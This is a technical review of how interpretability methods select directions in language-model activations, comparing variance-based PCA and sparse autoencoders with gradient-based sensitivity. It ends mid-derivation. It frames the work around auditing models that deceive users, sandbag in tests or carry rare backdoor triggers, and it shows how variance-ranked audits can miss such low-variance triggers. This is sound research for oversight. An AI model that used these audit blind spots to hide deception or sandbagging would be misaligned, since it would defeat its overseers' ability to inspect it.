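# Choosing interpretability directions by variance, by downstream influence, or by both

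## Activations, directions and the quantities being compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Most of this work is on language models. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. Later layers receive the text only in this form, so any information the model has computed about a sentence by a given layer must be encoded in its activations.

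A model that deceives its users, or deliberately underperforms during testing, may look harmless to anyone who studies only its inputs and outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that inspecting a model's internals could help catch such behaviour. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret, however, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have mostly used directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of these numbers, and it may track one concept even when no single number does.

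A space with thousands of dimensions contains far more directions than anyone could inspect, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them. Principal component analysis favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and so do sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Gradient methods favour directions to which later computation responds strongly. Partial least squares looks for directions that have high covariance with some later quantity, canonical correlation analysis looks for high correlation with it, and reduced-rank regression looks for the few directions that predict it best. Other methods combine variance with gradients. These rules can select very different directions in the same network.

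### Activations and how they vary

Write h for the activation at one layer and token position, a vector of d numbers. It helps to take h as centred: the auditor computes the average activation over a chosen set of inputs, the audit data, and subtracts it. A direction v is a vector of length one in the same space, and the projection

vᵀh = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

gives how far the activation extends along v.

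In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, h usually comes from the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this as a shared channel. At any layer, it equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. Each new component takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. An early component could therefore use a direction in the channel to pass a quantity to a later one. The architecture does not single out individual entries of the residual stream, so the direction can point anywhere.

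Models may not represent all their concepts along straight lines. Days of the week, for instance, seem to lie on a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset.

The activation covariance matrix records how activations spread out:

Σ = E[hhᵀ],

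where E is the average over the audit data. Its diagonal holds the variances of the d entries and its other cells hold their covariances, which are positive where two entries tend to rise together. The variance along any direction is vᵀΣv. Whitening rescales the activations to Σ^(−1/2)h, so that every direction has variance one. Σ describes the data as much as the network. With other inputs it would be a different matrix, and a direction that nothing in the audit data excites has a variance of zero, however much it may matter elsewhere.

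### Reading from a direction and writing along it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that an auditor fits to activations, for instance to predict from h whether a user has asked for something harmful. A linear probe computes rᵀh plus a constant, and r is then a reading direction. Steering goes the other way. It adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv,

and v serves as a writing direction if behaviour changes in the intended way. Ablation removes whatever the activation holds along v:

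h′ = h − (vᵀh)v.

When h is centred, ablating v sets the activation's component along v to its average and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. Later layers may write the missing component back, so ablation at a single layer can be too weak a test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore projects the direction out at every layer, so that no layer can write to it. As a negative control, it also ablates the direction in a model whose direction had failed validation. If behaviour changed there too, the intervention would be disturbing the model in some generic way.

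A good reading direction need not point to where the signal is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about brain recordings, and the same algebra applies to activations. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a heartbeat, and another records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the reading direction gives both sensors weights of equal size even though the second contains no signal. In another example from the paper, the means of two classes differ by (3, 0), so only channel 1 contains signal, but the optimal classifier weights channels 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 2. Channel 2 gets more weight because its noise is correlated with the noise in channel 1 and helps to cancel it. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92,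 compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

To find where the signal shows up, Haufe and colleagues convert the reading direction into what they call an activation pattern. Up to scale this is

a = Σr,

the covariance of each entry of h with the readout. In the two-channel case it comes out proportional to (1, 0), as it should. The mean difference, which is the average activation with a concept present minus the average with it absent, arrives at the same vector directly. That may be part of why mean differences tend to make better writing directions than probe weights do. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared the two for 50 concepts in four language models, and found the output about 26% more sensitive to movement along mean differences.

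A direction can detect a concept without error and still fail to control the model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe and the mean difference each separated the two kinds of question without error. But adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The direction that produces refusals lay at about 83° from a detection direction that the researchers had built from the model's output weights.

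The same experimenters also found a single direction that works for both reading and writing. The model wraps its JSON output in code fences. The direction separates fenced from clean output, and adding it removes the fences every time. They warn against using the angle between directions as a predictor, since many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same thing. Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Park and others, treat measurement and intervention as separate hypotheses, each with its own test.

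### What later computation reads

Finding a direction is only a step towards finding a mechanism. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, and Sharkey and colleagues want a description of any component to cover both what activates it and what happens afterwards. To recover a mechanism, an auditor who chooses among directions must find the ones that later computation uses and establish how it uses them.

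An experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) illustrates how much a direction's effect depends on what reads it downstream. The experimenters wrote a direction into a model at layer eight and installed a unit at layer ten that reads this direction and promotes an unrelated token in response. The direction alone raised that token by a factor of 1.1, the unit alone had no effect on it, and the two together raised it by a factor of 3.5.

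To express reading in numbers, fix a target y: an output score, a later layer's activation, or a concept label. Where the network computes y from h, the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂y/∂h, with one row for each coordinate of y and one column for each coordinate of h. A small step of size α along v changes y by approximately αJv. The squared length of that change is α²vᵀJᵀJv, and averaging over the audit data gives the sensitivity matrix

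G = E[JᵀJ],

so that vᵀGv is the mean squared response of y to a unit step along v, as far as the linear approximation holds. The squaring comes before the averaging, and this matters. A direction that raises y on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half has an average derivative of zero, but G still registers it.

When the target is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, researchers often insert a further matrix F, which gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens, and work with JᵀFJ. Shafran and Geva tested this local formula by taking steps of sizes from 0.3 to 128 along 64 random directions, and found that the output distribution shifted closely in line with its predictions. However, their matrix is computed for a single context, and the directions that matter most changed from context to context, so an average such as G can understate a direction that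 affects the output only in particular contexts.

### Three senses of influence

"Downstream influence" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

G measures the response per unit of movement, which is how far y would move if the activation moved one unit along v, regardless of whether activations ever move that far. It also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without affecting the network's behaviour. If a network carried some coordinate at a tenth of its present size and multiplied it by ten when reading it, every output would stay the same, but the response per unit along that coordinate would rise tenfold.

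Realized influence takes account of how much the data move along v. The simplest measure is variance times sensitivity,

(vᵀΣv)(vᵀGv),

which does not change under the rescaling just described, because the variance falls by the same factor of a hundred by which the squared response rises. It equals the mean squared effect of the actual variation only if the size of the movement and the strength of the response are unrelated across inputs. For a mechanism that switches on its own reader they are closely related, and the product of the two averages can then be far too low.

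Association is a statistical link between h and y, measured without intervening on the network. The cross-covariance matrix C = E[hyᵀ], with y centred too, holds the covariance of every activation coordinate with every target coordinate, and dividing by the standard deviations turns these into correlations. In a linear network C = ΣJᵀ, so a coordinate that has no effect on the output can still covary strongly with it, provided it covaries with a coordinate that does affect the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such variables "epiphenomenal", meaning that a probe can recover them from the activations although they have no causal connection to the model's output. If y is a concept label that a person supplied, association is the only link between h and y that can be measured, because the network does not compute the label and so no Jacobian exists.

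The first two senses are causal, while association is not. But causal measures can still mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it equals x and comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and Makelov et al. call such a direction causally disconnected. Changing unit 2 would strongly affect the output, but it is zero for every input, and they call it dormant.

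The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out unit 3. Patching along v replaces the component in that direction with its value on another input x′. The hidden units become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is exactly x′. This happens because the patch carries variation from the disconnected unit into the dormant one, but by this test v looks like the place where the network stores its input. The product of variance and sensitivity fails in the same way, because it equals the variance of x both along v and for unit 3.

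The effect also occurs in real models. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Patching one direction inside a late component cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire component raised it by 8%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) classes this as an effect the network itself does not produce.

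### A four-coordinate example

An invented layer with four coordinates makes a test case for every selection rule, small enough to check by hand. The variances are 100, 4, 0.04 and 0.0001. Coordinates 1 and 2 have covariance 10, which is a correlation of 0.5, and the rest are independent. The later computation is a single weighted sum,

y = wᵀh, with w = (0, 1, 5, 10).

Coordinate 1 has high variance but no effect on y. Coordinate 2 holds ordinary content. Coordinate 3 has low variance but a strong effect on y. Coordinate 4 is a hidden trigger of the kind an auditor might fear, equal to 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise (before centring, which shifts it by a negligible 0.0001). Because y is linear, the Jacobian is wᵀ on every input and G = wwᵀ, with diagonal entries 0, 1, 25 and 100.

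The variance of y is

wᵀΣw = 1² × 4 + 5² × 0.04 + 10² × 0.0001 = 4 + 1 + 0.01 = 5.01.

The covariance of 10 drops out, since coordinate 1 has weight zero.

| Coordinate | Variance | Response of y per unit of movement | Realized influence (variance × squared response) | Correlation with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, loud and unread | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2, ordinary content | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.89 |
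| 3, quiet and strongly read | 0.04 | 5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4, trigger | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Coordinates 1 and 3 have the same correlation with the output y, so an auditor who looked only at each coordinate's correlation could not tell them apart. However, setting coordinate 1 to any value would leave y unchanged.

Some directions in real models have high variance but little influence on the output. At the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) moved that layer's activations a fixed distance along various directions and measured how much the next-token prediction shifted. The average shift was 0.12 nats (a nat is a unit of information) for the eight directions of highest variance and 0.56 nats for eight random directions.

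The problem that Makelov and colleagues described also occurs here. Coordinate 1 is causally disconnected in their sense. Mixing it equally with the trigger gives v = (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, along which the variance is about 50 and the squared response is 50. Their product is 2,500, about five hundred times the variance of y. The direction (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 has the same score, and on real data the effects of the two directions almost completely cancel. Variance times sensitivity is therefore reliable for the four coordinates in the table, but not for an arbitrary direction.

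The trigger contributes 0.01 of y's variance of 5.01, or 0.2%, but it moves y by 10 when it fires. The standard deviation of y is √5.01 ≈ 2.24, so one firing is a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations. If coordinates 2 and 3 follow a normal distribution, they push y above 10 on their own in about four of every million inputs. The trigger fires in a hundred of every million, and y ends up above 10 in roughly half of those cases. The trigger would then account for more than nine in ten of the outputs above 10.

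The trigger is dormant by Makelov and colleagues' definition, because swapping its value between two randomly chosen inputs almost never changes anything. Activating a dormant direction is an experimental error in their setting, but it may be how an auditor discovers a backdoor. The audit data may also not contain the trigger. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including no firing, in which case the measured variance of coordinate 4 is exactly zero.

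## Directions that maximize activation variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from 1901 and ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Barez and colleagues trace an early use on neural networks to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. PCA needs only activations, so an auditor can run it without labels, gradients or any hypothesis about what the network is doing. But it doesn't account for what later layers do with the activations, which causes most of its failures.

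### Deriving the components

PCA looks for the direction v that maximizes vᵀΣv subject to vᵀv = 1. Setting the derivative of vᵀΣv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero gives

Σv = λv,

so v must be an eigenvector of the activation covariance matrix, and the variance along it equals the eigenvalue λ. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second maximizes variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are d components. Their eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each component accounts for a definite share of it.

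The same directions also solve a compression problem. Suppose an auditor wants to reduce each activation to k numbers and rebuild it with the smallest possible squared error. Let the columns of V be k perpendicular directions, so that the rebuilt activation is VVᵀh. The rebuilt part and the lost part are perpendicular, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

E‖h − VVᵀh‖² = total variance − (v₁ᵀΣv₁ + … + v_kᵀΣv_k).

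The total is fixed, so the smallest error goes with the largest captured variance, and the best k directions are the top k components.

PCA finds only perpendicular directions, but the directions a network uses may not be perpendicular. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a bank of image filters whose responses depended on the frequency, angle and phase of stripes. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which does not require perpendicular directions, recovered all three. The researchers suspect that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular, but they did not test this. They judged success by looking at visualizations.

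The shape of a component can also come from the method. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites several reports of oscillating components in data that do not oscillate. This can happen when the covariance between two measurements depends only on how far apart they are in time or space, because the eigenvectors are then close to sine waves, whatever process produced the data. A wave or circle in a PCA plot therefore needs an independent check before anyone treats it as part of a mechanism.

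### The components of the four-coordinate example

In the four-coordinate layer, only coordinates 1 and 2 covary, so the calculation comes down to a two-by-two block with variances 100 and 4 and covariance 10. Its eigenvalues are

λ = (104 ± √(104² − 4 × 300)) / 2 = 101.03 and 2.97.

| Component | Direction | Share of variance | Change in y per unit move | Contribution to variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
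| 1 | (0.995, 0.103, 0, 0) | 97.1% | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 2 | (−0.103, 0.995, 0, 0) | 2.9% | 0.99 | 2.94 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.04% | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.01 |

A unit move along the first component changes y by only 0.10, and that change comes entirely from the component's slight tilt towards coordinate 2. The component correlates with y at 0.46 and contributes 1.06 to the variance of y only because activations vary so much along it, with a standard deviation of about 10.

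An auditor who kept the first two components would retain 99.96% of the variance. The reconstructed activations would lack both the trigger and coordinate 3, which accounts for a fifth of the variance of y. Whenever the trigger fired, y would be wrong by roughly 10 or more, but omitting the trigger adds only 0.0001 to the squared reconstruction error, about one millionth of the total variance of 104.

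Like the response per unit of movement, the components depend on scale. If the network wrote coordinate 1 at a tenth of its present size, y would not change, but the first component would become (0.290, 0.957, 0, 0), which points mostly at ordinary content. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have very different first components.

The same problem occurs in regression, where a common way to predict y from many correlated variables is to keep only the first few principal components as predictors. Ian Jolliffe warned in 1982 that components with small variance can matter as much as those with large variance. Ali Hadi and Robert Ling showed in 1998 that the last component, which this method always discards, can contribute everything to the prediction while the others contribute nothing. The four-coordinate layer is an example if the later computation depends only on the trigger,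 so that y = 10h₄. The fourth component then has a correlation of 1 with y, while the other three, which hold 99.9999% of the variance, have none. We cannot detect this problem from Σ alone, because Σ contains no information about y.

### Squared error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and uses many more of them than there are dimensions. In a common version, called TopK, an encoder computes a long list of coefficients from h, keeps the k largest positive ones and sets the others to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

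ĥ = b + Dz,

where z holds the coefficients, b is a constant vector and each column of D is a direction of length one. Researchers call these entries features. Training minimizes E‖h − ĥ‖², sometimes with a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

To see what this loss rewards, measure the error along the principal components. Squared length is the same in any set of perpendicular axes, so, once the average error is zero,

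E‖h − ĥ‖² = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λ_d u_d,

where uᵢ is the fraction of the variance along component i that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Each fraction counts in proportion to its variance. If a component has variance 100, missing 1% of it costs as much as missing twenty-five components the size of coordinate 3.

Sparsity gives rare directions a chance of being learned that PCA does not. A feature that fires on a fraction p of inputs with size a can reduce the loss by about pa², which is 0.0001 for the trigger. But the dictionary has a limited number of entries, and the trigger competes for one with every direction that would reduce the loss more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, conclude that autoencoders trained on squared error may neglect features that play an important part in a model's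 computations. Some newer dictionaries are trained on the model's downstream loss instead, so their training favors different features.

### Massive activations

This weighting matters more because variance in many language models is spread very unevenly across directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This happens because early layers write enormous values into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Later attention heads use these tokens as "attention sinks", attending to them when there is nothing useful to collect elsewhere. The model therefore uses the first component, unlike coordinate 1 of the example, but the component has little to do with what the text means.

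A dominant first component also inflates the fraction of variance explained, the usual score for an autoencoder. If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained fraction of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, about 890 times the unexplained fraction of the total.

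Delisle and Tan then asked whether a model's most important features recur when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set that feature to zero, and counted it as recurring if the other autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. One would expect important features to be the most reproducible, since the model should constrain them most.

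Delisle and Tan argue that a dictionary can rebuild one dominant direction in many ways. A single feature can point along it, or dozens can point partly along it while their remaining parts cancel out. The TopK rule limits how many features are active but not how large they are, so it doesn't determine which solution a run reaches, and each run settles on a different set of features. Removing one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation and harms the model. When they removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the first component, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested. The importance scores therefore largely measured a side effect of how the dictionary had divided up one direction, even though they came from interventions.

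Two changes to training support this account. One adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which raises the training loss of the many-feature solution. On GPT-2, this increased the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no decline in reconstruction quality. The other subtracts the first component before training and adds it back afterwards. This raised the recurring share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, and reduced the error on the remaining variance in every model, by as much as a third.

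To test control, Delisle and Tan edited five of the top features to try to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are". Removing the first component from training raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but the rate stayed below 10% in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. About a third to a half of the features in the whole dictionary still had no match in another run, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but not why sparse autoencoders are unstable in general.

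### What the low-variance remainder contributes

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) directly tested how much performance GPT-2, a model with 768 dimensions and 12 blocks, loses when it keeps only the top components of its activations. Salfati fitted components to the residual stream on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text, projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top components, and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better.

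| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity, which means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell to about a third of its original value.

The result is strong evidence that GPT-2 depends heavily on its low-variance directions taken together. It is weaker evidence against the top components, because Salfati did not report the effect of keeping 256 other directions instead, which might well be worse. Damage in one block may also compound in the next. Massive activations probably account for part of the effect. Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance at block 6 of the same model along a single component. If the same held here, keeping 99% of the total variance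 would discard a third of the variance outside that component. The two studies used different text, so this is only a rough guide. Salfati's own explanation is that importance equals variance times sensitivity, and that averaged sensitivity is about the same in every direction.

Features can explain much of the variance without being needed for correct answers. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations in the two-name task that Makelov and colleagues also used. The whole dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance, and fifteen features that respond to particular names explained 31%. Ablating all fifteen at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Ablation did reduce the correct name's lead in the model's raw scores by 0.7, but that lead averaged 3.7 beforehand, so the loss rarely changed which name scored higher.

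### Easy and common features take more variance

Ranking directions by variance would still be a sensible way to start if variance even roughly tracked importance. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks in which several features had exactly equal roles. In the simplest case, a small network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output gave the parity of four others (whether an odd number of them were on). The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on held-out data.

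In the last hidden layer, the easy feature nevertheless accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters that corresponded entirely to the easy feature, so an observer could have concluded that the network did nothing else. With only two components kept, the network always got the easy output right, but its accuracy on the hard output stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard feature into later components.

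The hard feature influenced the output despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues computed a mean difference for each feature and added multiples of it to the activations. Each mean difference flipped its own feature's output on every test input and affected the other feature's output only at extreme sizes. Flipping the hard feature's output took a smaller addition. The hard feature resembled coordinate 3 in the four-coordinate example.

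Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning explains some of it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network computed both without error. The bias does not always hold. Some image networks represented shape most strongly even though it was the hardest feature to learn, and training with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature.

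These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, so applying the result to a large language model is a guess. If it does apply, audits that rank directions by variance could miss behaviors such as deliberate underperformance in tests. That behavior would presumably depend on a complicated condition that is rarely met in training, and both complexity and rarity reduced a feature's share of variance in these networks.

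### Are concepts in the quiet directions?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report what looks like the same pattern in real language models. They took 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as male and female or a country and its capital, and computed mean differences at the final layer of 17 models. They then ranked directions from high to low variance and measured what share of the total variance the top directions accounted for by the point where they captured half the squared length of a concept direction. The average was 93%, compared with 76% for random directions. A mean difference cancels whatever the two words share, which might create such a pattern artificially, but the pattern remained when they repeated the analysis in a few models with sparse autoencoder features and with probe weights.

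This variance is not activation variance, though. Acharya and colleagues ranked directions by the covariance of the output vocabulary vectors, and they list this among the study's limitations. These vectors are the rows of a matrix W that turns a final activation into one score for each token. The choice of matrix changes what the result means. A unit move along u changes the scores by Wu, and the mean squared change over N tokens is

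uᵀWᵀWu / N.

This equals what the researchers call the variance along u, apart from a small constant they add for numerical stability, because they do not centre the vectors. If we ignore the normalization step just before the output, the token scores respond most strongly to their high-variance directions. The finding then means that these word-level concepts lie along directions to which the output responds weakly. This is a result about the sensitivity matrix G and does not establish where the concepts lie in Σ.

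A steering experiment from the same study is consistent with this interpretation. The researchers took the parts of each concept direction that lie along the top and bottom tenths of the ranking and added each part to the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top part raised perplexity by 383% and the bottom part by 223%. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar asymmetry, but Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did not. The main pattern also has exceptions. Concepts in the two small Llama 3.2 models ranked no lower than random directions, and those in OLMoE-1B-7B ranked higher.

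### The case for variance

High-variance components can be meaningful and useful. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The researchers generated images showing what changes along a component or a neuron's axis, and asked 22 people to tell the real sequence from a random one. On average, people did better with components in every layer. In most layers, ablating the highest-variance components also reduced the classifier's accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance neurons. This is good evidence that components are a better set of axes than neurons, but weaker evidence that variance is the right way to rank directions, since both components and neurons were ranked by variance.

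High-variance directions may also be more informative in image classifiers, because the network only has to separate the classes, so its activations should vary with class. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) found that in the later half of a residual network, components accounting for 20–40% of the variance were enough for 90% of the classification accuracy. But the low-variance components of intermediate layers still held information that improved one type of classifier.

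To detect harmful requests, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, computed the first principal component of activations from 200 harmless prompts and flagged any new prompt whose activation made an unusual angle with it, so fitting required no harmful examples. On six versions of two small Qwen models, the method scored between 0.937 and 0.964 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless prompts. One component worked better than two, three or four.

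A follow-up by the same researcher, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), weakens the case considerably. Across 12 models, projection onto the first harmless component scored only 0.665, while a mean difference fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples scored 0.975. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the mean difference caught 71% of harmful prompts and the component caught fewer than 5%. The mean difference lay about 82° from the first component. A random direction in spaces of this size would be within about 2° of a right angle, so the overlap is real, but it accounts for only about 2% of the mean difference's squared length.

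The follow-up also reports that every prompt in AdvBench, the harmful set in both studies, ends in a full stop, while most prompts in the harmless set do not. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark separates the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed these marks before measuring anything. The earlier detector used the activation at the last token, where a full stop would have the most effect, so punctuation could account for some of its success. Comparing the two studies does not settle this, because the follow-up also took activations from all the tokens of a prompt and scored the component differently.

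### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq made a more general objection in a 2025 essay, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that some of the statistical structure in activations comes from the data and plays no part in the model's computation. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation will find features that explain this structure well, but these may differ from the features the model uses, and the two cannot be distinguished from the activations alone. The objection applies to sparse autoencoders as much as to PCA, since both try to describe the activations efficiently.

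In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, whose weights were still random, with at least 98% accuracy. Structure in the inputs had passed through the random weights, although the network had not yet learned to use it.

Training has some reason to remove an unused high-variance direction if it interferes with quantities the model needs, since the residual stream has limited room. But if the weights of later components are perpendicular to the direction, as w is to coordinate 1 in the example, it doesn't affect them, and the loss gives training no reason to remove it. A language model also has to predict text, so it would benefit from representing nearly any regularity in the text. That makes it more likely that the model uses a given regularity somewhere, but an auditor usually needs to answer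 the narrower question of whether the model uses it at this layer and for this behaviour.

A more practical reply is to use variance to find candidate directions and interventions to choose between them. This deals reasonably well with high-variance directions that the model doesn't use, because steering or ablation can show that they have no effect, although the unstable autoencoder features show that ablation results can mislead too. It does not help with low-variance directions that matter. An auditor who tests only the top fifty components of a layer will never test the trigger, because its variance is too low to rank among them.

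## Directions that maximize downstream sensitivity

An auditor who ranks directions by variance won't find the trigger in the four-coordinate example, but the later computation responds more strongly to the trigger than to anything else. Ranking directions by that response takes more work than PCA because it requires gradients and a choice of target. However, it excludes directions that later layers don't use, such as coordinate 1, which has 96% of the variance.

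### Deriving the sensitive directions

The mean squared response of y to a unit step along v is vᵀGv. Maximizing it over directions of length one is the PCA problem with G in place of Σ, so the solution satisfies

Gv = λv,

and the most sensitive direction is the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. Engineers use the same construction to simplify simulations that have many inputs, and they call the space spanned by the top few eigenvectors the active subspace. If an eigenvalue is zero, then Jv = 0 on every audit input, and a small step along that eigenvector never changes y.

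Dropping a direction with a small but nonzero eigenvalue is safe only if the data do not vary much along it, so engineers usually rescale their inputs to comparable ranges first. The variances in the four-coordinate layer differ by a factor of a million.

In that layer G = wwᵀ, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 0 + 1 + 25 + 100 = 126. The corresponding eigenvector is w scaled to length one, (0, 0.089, 0.445, 0.891).

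| Coordinate | Share of the direction's squared length | Share of the variance of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, loud and unread | 0% | 0% |
| 2, ordinary content | 0.8% | 79.8% |
| 3, quiet and strongly read | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| 4, trigger | 79.4% | 0.2% |

This direction is perfect for reading y. The projection onto it is y divided by 11.2, so its correlation with y is 1, even though it holds only 0.04% of the activation variance. But the direction is a misleading guide to what usually drives y, because the coordinate behind four-fifths of the variation in y makes up less than 1% of the direction. The weights also depend on scale, as they do for principal components. If the trigger were ten times larger in the activations and had a weight of 1, its share of the direction would fall from 79% to 4%.

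### Sensitivity of the output distribution

For a language model, the natural target is its prediction of the next token. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. The usual measure of how far the prediction moves is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Summing the squared changes in the scores would be a poor measure, because the sum can be large when the probabilities barely change. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect on the probabilities, and a large change to the score of a one-in-a-billion token has almost none.

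Suppose a step changes the scores by δ. The new probability of token i is pᵢ exp(δᵢ) / E_p[exp(δ)], where E_p is an average over tokens weighted by p. Putting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(p ‖ p′) = log E_p[exp(δ)] − E_p[δ].

For small δ, the first term is approximately E_p[δ] + ½Var_p(δ). The averages cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½Var_p(δ) = ½δᵀFδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

This F is also the Jacobian of softmax. A step of size α along v changes the scores by about αJv, so

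KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀJᵀFJv,

and the top eigenvectors of JᵀFJ are the directions along which a small step changes the prediction most. There is no term in α alone, because the divergence starts at zero and cannot go negative.

The weighting by probability is a drawback for audits because a direction that promotes something the model almost never writes on the audit data will look insensitive, even if a large enough step might make the model write it. Raising the score of a token with probability 0.5 by δ adds δ²/8 to the divergence. The same increase for a token with probability 0.001 adds about δ²/2,000, which is 250 times less.

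For a model with 8 billion parameters, J has more than 100,000 rows in every context, so Shafran and Geva avoid building it. One pass of automatic differentiation gives Jv, multiplying by F gives the change in probabilities, and backpropagation then gives JᵀFJv. Repeating these multiplications is enough to estimate the top eigenvectors. In their tests on random directions, the predicted divergence stayed close to the observed divergence for tokens up to 16 positions after the intervention.

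### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A large change in the output need not be the change an auditor wants. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses some concept and a 0 for every other token, so that rᵀp is the probability that the next token expresses it. To first order, a unit step along v changes this probability by

rᵀFJv = Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv),

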